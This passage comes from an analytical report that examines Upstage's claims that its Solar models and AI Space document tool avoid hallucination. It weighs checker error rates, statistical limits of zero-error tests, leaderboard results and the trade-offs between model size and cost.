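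The check also holds back 125 answers, of which 45, or 36%, were grounded. That share rises as the model improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are ungrounded, the same check catches 16 and wrongly flags 49, so three out of four flags are false. Employees who review the flagged answers may stop taking the flags seriously.

Sending the 125 answers back to the model recovers some of them, but the company also delivers more ungrounded answers. Suppose 40% of the second attempts are ungrounded, because many of these questions are hard. With the same error rates, the checker passes about 71 grounded answers and ten ungrounded ones. The company then delivers about 956 answers instead of 875, but 3.1% of them are ungrounded.

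Published results for a similar system also fall well short of zero hallucination. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline on 650 questions from five benchmarks. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first answers from memory, and the pipeline delivers this answer if its confidence score is high enough. Otherwise, the pipeline searches trusted sources and then, if needed, the open web. The model writes a new answer, and the pipeline splits it into single claims and compares them with the search results. If no answer passes, the user gets an apology. The researchers set the temperature to zero for consistency.

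With a larger model as judge, the pipeline beat the same kind of model without search in up to 83.7% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark. Groundedness scores for factual answers ranged from 78.8% to 86.4%. These figures describe a whole pipeline with a small model on deliberately hard questions, so they don't give an error rate for its checking step, let alone for Upstage's checker. The pipeline still tended to go along with questions that contained a false premise. For example, a customer who asks why the policy covers a treatment that it excludes may get an answer that assumes the treatment is covered.

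Haque and colleagues also warn that a language model used as a judge may reinforce another model's mistakes. This could plausibly happen at Upstage, since a Solar model and a checker from the same family might misread a clause in the same way. A checker doesn't have to be large, though. The paper cites MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model that matched GPT-4's performance at a 400th of the cost, so running the check on Solar Mini was a reasonable choice.

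Upstage could support its claim by having people label a few thousand Korean and English answers as grounded or not, without seeing the checker's verdicts. It could then publish how often the checker passes ungrounded answers, rejects grounded ones, and returns "notSure". A customer can run the same test on a few hundred of its own answers.

The customer also bears most of the risk. Under its 2026 terms, Upstage gives no warranty that outputs are accurate or reliable, and it limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous six months, unless it acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Software companies commonly use such clauses, so they aren't evidence that the checker works badly. A large client can negotiate a separate agreement that takes precedence, but under the standard terms, an insurer that wrongly promises cover because the checker passed a bad answer could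 recover at most six months' fees.

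## Whether document-backed models are more reliable than larger ones

A checker can catch an error only after a model has made it. Upstage designed its document products to prevent errors by giving the model a readable copy of the right page and linking each answer to the place it came from. Upstage's claim that its compact models match or beat much larger ones is separate, because a customer can give the same documents to a large general-purpose model.

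### From a scanned page to a cited answer

Document Parse, the first product in the chain, turns scans, PDFs and tables into structured text that a model can read. For example, an insurance policy might have a table with rows for surgery and hospital stays, and columns for the maximum payment and the customer's own share. A program that copies only the characters may produce a string of four amounts, leaving the language model to guess which amount belongs where. If the text keeps the rows and columns, the model can match each amount to the right row and column.

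Next, a search program has to find the right passage. Jeon (2024) describes in *Case Study* how this works in BIG KINDS AI, a news search service that Upstage built for the Korea Press Foundation on about 82 million articles. A query engine first works out what the user wants to know and extracts the core of the question. The system then retrieves results in two stages, first collecting candidates and then ranking them precisely. The language model answers from the top results and cites its sources.

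The two stages save much computing. If a precise ranking program took a hundredth of a second per article, it would need more than nine days to rank 82 million articles, but only one second to rank 100 candidates. The first stage is the weak point, because the ranking program can't recover an article that never became a candidate. Users can also limit a search by date, which helps them avoid outdated news.

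Jeon writes that the service answers "without succumbing to hallucination concerns". The evidence is a final quality score of 86, against the foundation's target of 80. The foundation's evaluators apparently gave an average of 92.2, and Upstage's own gave 82.5. The case study omits how many points depended on accuracy, so the score can't be converted into an error rate. Upstage also found its service better than generic ones not specialised in the customer's data, but that comparison tests the benefit of having the archive more than the quality of the model.

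Upstage markets AI Space, a tool that answers questions about documents, to health-care and insurance companies. It converts a document to HTML, the markup language of web pages, which can label every heading, row and cell. Each answer comes with a citation that gives the page number, section and exact coordinates on the page. If the document lacks the information, AI Space is supposed to report that instead of answering.

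### The "hallucination-free" claim

*Hallucination-Free AI for Healthcare & Insurance*, an Upstage post by Mirae Lee dated 11 November 2025, claims that AI Space "eliminates hallucinations". Its main evidence is one question about a 19-page patient assessment, which was whether the patient has problems remembering important things. ChatGPT answered yes, and AI Space answered that it was not clear. Nobody had ticked a box for that question on the form, so AI Space was right.

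A wrong "yes" in a medical file could do harm, and the example shows a real weakness. But Upstage chose the example, and the post doesn't name the version of ChatGPT or mention a second attempt. ChatGPT may also have misread the blank box as ticked rather than invented an answer. A tool that answered "not clear" to every question would have passed too, so a fair test would include many ticked boxes as well as blank ones.

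The other evidence is a sentence about customer evaluations and internal tests, in which Upstage has not observed hallucination "when answers require a matching source span and coordinates are enforced". A source span is the stretch of text that an answer relies on. Upstage has not published these tests or said how many questions they contained, and the number matters. If n randomly chosen questions produce no error, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

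1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n when n is large. After 300 questions without an error, the true rate could still be 1%. An insurer that wanted to rule out more than one error in a thousand would need about 3,000.

Upstage's post defines hallucination as information that doesn't exist in the source but that the AI presents as fact. A system that lets through only answers with a matching source passage has already removed most hallucinations under that definition. Similarly, Tay (2025) argues in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that research tools can virtually eliminate invented references by checking every cited work against a database, but that this can't stop a model from misrepresenting a work that exists.

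An answer can cite a real passage in a document and still be wrong or misleading. For example, the tool might report that a patient has diabetes and correctly cite the page and coordinates of a ticked box, when that box records a family history of diabetes. Similarly, if page 4 of an insurance policy covers physiotherapy but page 31 limits it to 12 sessions, an answer based only on page 4 misleads the customer even though it matches the cited page.

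The condition doesn't rule out reading errors either. If Document Parse misses a faint tick, the structured text shows an empty box, and an answer based on that text will match it. The tool may also report that information is absent when it is on another page. An insurer could reject a valid claim because of that mistake, though few people would call it a hallucination.

Coordinates do make such mistakes quicker to find. An employee who can jump to the right box on page 7 can check an answer in seconds instead of searching 19 pages. That is a good reason to buy the tool, provided someone checks the answers.

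### What Upstage claimed against larger models

The comparison with larger models began in the summer of 2023 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In July, Upstage's 30-billion-parameter model scored 67 points, passing Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Upstage's own 70-billion-parameter model then scored 72.3, just above the 71.9 of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Upstage built both of its models by fine-tuning Meta's.

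In September 2023, Upstage published an interview about this success with the engineer Kim Sang-hoon, who is not Sung Kim. He said that GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters and that he expected smaller models to overtake ChatGPT. He also said the ranking averaged four tests, on reasoning, common sense, knowledge in many fields, and truthfulness. The truthfulness test was TruthfulQA, which he equated with AI hallucination. Models scored only in the 40s on it before fine-tuning, so the team had the most room for improvement there.

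TruthfulQA is a narrower test. It asks questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds. The model gets no document to read, so the test can't measure whether an answer is faithful to one. A model that avoids these misconceptions may still invent the amount on a hospital bill.

The averaging also made it easy for a model to raise its overall score through TruthfulQA alone. An extra 20 points on that test raised the average by five. Upstage's average was 0.4 points above GPT-3.5's, a lead equivalent to 1.6 points on a single test.

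The compact Solar model of December 2023 scored 74.2 points, the highest of the open models on the leaderboard. A joint announcement published by Amazon (2024) credited that score partly to "hallucination prevention" and concluded that Solar matched or outperformed larger models. In the announcement, Sung Kim promised "the most reliable and innovative AI solutions for corporate applications" but did not compare model sizes.

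At a media day in April 2025, Upstage presented Solar DocVLM, a model due that June that would read text and images together. According to Asia Economy, Upstage said it was more accurate than Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report includes no benchmark or score. An OCR company's model could well beat a general-purpose one at reading Korean forms, but that wouldn't make its answers more accurate on other tasks.

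A caption in the report quotes Sung Kim as calling the new model "Superior to LLaMA and Gemini", again without giving a number. He also said that few companies had developed everything from OCR to a language model themselves, and that the next version of Solar had the best benchmark results among models developed in Korea.

### What tests show about size

The most direct evidence on how size affects models that answer from documents is a little old. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) tested models from four families, ranging from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, on questions supplied with relevant passages. A separate program checked whether each sentence of an answer was supported by those passages or by the model's training text. Most sentences from the smallest models had no such support. Size made little difference between 1 and 12 billion parameters,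 but the models with 40 and 180 billion did clearly better.

Even so, about a quarter of the largest model's outputs that contained a correct answer were ungrounded. People agreed with 82 of the 100 checking-program verdicts they reviewed, so the exact share is uncertain. Current models are much better, but the study does not support the idea that a small model with documents is more faithful than a large model with the same documents. The Korean results in *K-HALU* are consistent with this. Open-source models were far worse than closed ones such as GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations in text from seven fields, though the models differed in more than size.

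Newer results show that knowing a lot and knowing when to stay silent are separate abilities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, which models answer from memory. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its hallucination rate is

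wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly.

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. Large models led on accuracy, answering up to 67% of questions correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it either answers wrongly or declines, so a model can have a low rate even if many of its answers are wrong. For example, a model that answers five questions in 100 correctly and one wrongly, and declines the other 94, has a hallucination rate of 1/95, or about 1%, although one in six of its answers is wrong.

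By November, large models led on both measures. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that dropped questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon also had the best net score, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. The best net score a year earlier was 4.8. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about one in 14 of the answers it gave was false. That error rate is poor for an insurer, but the questions are hard and the model has no documents.

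Artificial Analysis has included Upstage in its charts, but no Solar model is among the three leaders it names for accuracy, hallucination rate or net score. Upstage prefers to quote Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of about ten tests. A preview of Solar Open 2 scored 44.4 on the index in June 2026, which Upstage compared to OpenAI's GPT-5. AA-Omniscience is only one part of the index, so a model can score well overall despite a poor hallucination rate.

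Upstage's *Solar Open 2* scored 62.3 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to its model card, published in July 2026. Its predecessor, with 102 billion parameters, scored 36.0. The new model has 250 billion parameters but uses only 15 billion for each token, an arrangement called a mixture of experts. Upstage also changed the design and the training, so the gain doesn't come from size alone.

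The scores of Solar's rivals don't closely follow size either. Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion parameters, scored 61.0, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion, scored 63.7. Command A+ has 218 billion and scored only 46.0, yet it had the third-lowest hallucination rate in November's AA-Omniscience results, at 14%. A model that is good at declining to answer when it doesn't know can thus still be mediocre at working through a long contract. The card includes no hallucination test results for Solar.

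The age of a model may matter more than its size. The 20-model analysis that 안 reported on, Queen and Zou's *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), retested 50 well-known findings on models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained. One expired finding, from 2023, was that 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. Models have also largely stopped missing facts in the middle of long texts, which makes it easier to give a general-purpose model a whole file.

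Hallucination has weakened but not disappeared in the specialised fields where Upstage sells. Models' preference for their own output has grown, which is a reason not to rely on one Solar model to grade another. These trends are by release date and don't distinguish large models from small ones. 안 also cites Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who warns that fake citations in published papers have risen sharply since 2023, partly because many people still use older models. A bank that keeps the same private LLM for years could also end up using an outdated model.

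None of these tests covers AI Space as a whole, from the scan to the cited answer. Artificial Analysis now runs some that come closer, including one on fragmented medical records like those insurers review. Upstage could separate the effect of the documents from that of the model by giving Solar and a larger model the same parsed files, then repeating the questions with the raw scans. If the larger model did as well as Solar with the parsed files, the advantage would come from Document Parse.

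### Choosing a smaller model without an accuracy lead

A company may still have good reasons to choose the smaller model. Solar Mini 4, released in October 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses three billion at a time. It can run on a single graphics processor after quantisation, which stores each parameter with less precision to save memory. Companies can install it on their own servers, according to 이 (2026) in *비용 낮추고 성능 높였다…업스테이지 '솔라 미니 4' 공개*. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient files outside its network can't process them with a better model that runs only in someone else's data centre.

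A smaller model's lower running costs can outweigh a few more errors. If an insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, and the larger model gets 1% of them wrong and the smaller one 1.5%, the smaller model makes 50 more mistakes. If each costs 20,000 won to correct, the smaller model is cheaper overall when it saves more than one million won a month in running costs. The calculation would change greatly if one of those 50 mistakes were wrongly refusing to cover an operation.

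This argument is weaker for Upstage's largest model, Solar Open 2. Kim said at its launch that it can run on two Nvidia B200 processors, while some recent models need 16 (안, 2026, *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현*). Upstage's model card lists four H200 processors as the minimum and eight as the recommended number. The figure of two fits the compressed version that Upstage's partner Nota AI presented at the same event.

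On Korean material, Solar Open 2 competes well with the models Upstage chose for comparison. It scored 75.5 on a Korean law test, against 75.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and 93.0 on medical exam questions, against 94.2. But the two closed models in the comparison, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are their developers' smaller models. The results show that a Korean firm loses little by choosing Solar over those two, but they don't show that Solar matches the best models available.

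### Solar's growth and Kim's pitch in 2026

Upstage has moved away from small models. Solar had 10.7 billion parameters in December 2023 and 22 billion by the April 2025 media day. In August 2025, after the South Korean government chose Upstage as one of five teams to develop independent Korean AI models, Upstage vice president Kwon Sunil said the company had limited Solar's size to suit business customers. It now aimed for the highest possible performance, with a model of 100 billion parameters at first and eventually 300 billion. Asia Economy's *Upstage Aims for 'AI Technology Leadership' with New 300B-Parameter Solar Model* lists safety and reliability as one of three aims, alongside world-class knowledge and tool use by agents.

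Solar Open 2 has about 23 times as many parameters as the first Solar, but uses only 1.4 times as many for each token. Upstage has since doubled the servers for Solar's development from 60 to 120, according to 김미정 (2026) in *래블업, 업스테이지 '솔라' 규모 확대 뒷받침*. The company still sells compact models for routine work, but its spending on larger ones suggests it thinks size matters even with good documents.

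In his 2026 statements, Kim put agents and national independence first. According to DigitalToday (2026), he argued at the June media day that any country can cut off access to its AI, and cited the US decision to block foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The block ended on 1 July. A Korean bank might reasonably call a model unreliable if a foreign government can switch it off, but that is a separate issue from whether the model's answers are true.

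He also measured success by how many tokens customers use. In BizHankook's *Upstage Company Launched*, he calls this the basis of an AI company's competitiveness and gives it as a reason for taking over the portal Daum. Token use doesn't reliably indicate accuracy, since an agent also uses more tokens when it repeats a failed step. DigitalToday attributes the event's remark about hallucination in Daum's specialised searches to Lee Kun-soo, head of Daum's operator AXZ, not to Kim.

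Kim now presents reliability mostly as usefulness at work. In July he said users who tried Solar Open 2 would find it good enough for their jobs, whatever its benchmark scores. In August he wrote on Facebook that Solar Pro 4 was 20–30% better than Solar Open 2 at document work, operating a computer by text commands and using tools over several turns. He named no test and, according to 이, called the model small but useful. In December he came closer to addressing factual accuracy when he said people will trust AI only if its answers are current, but that applies to large and small models alike.
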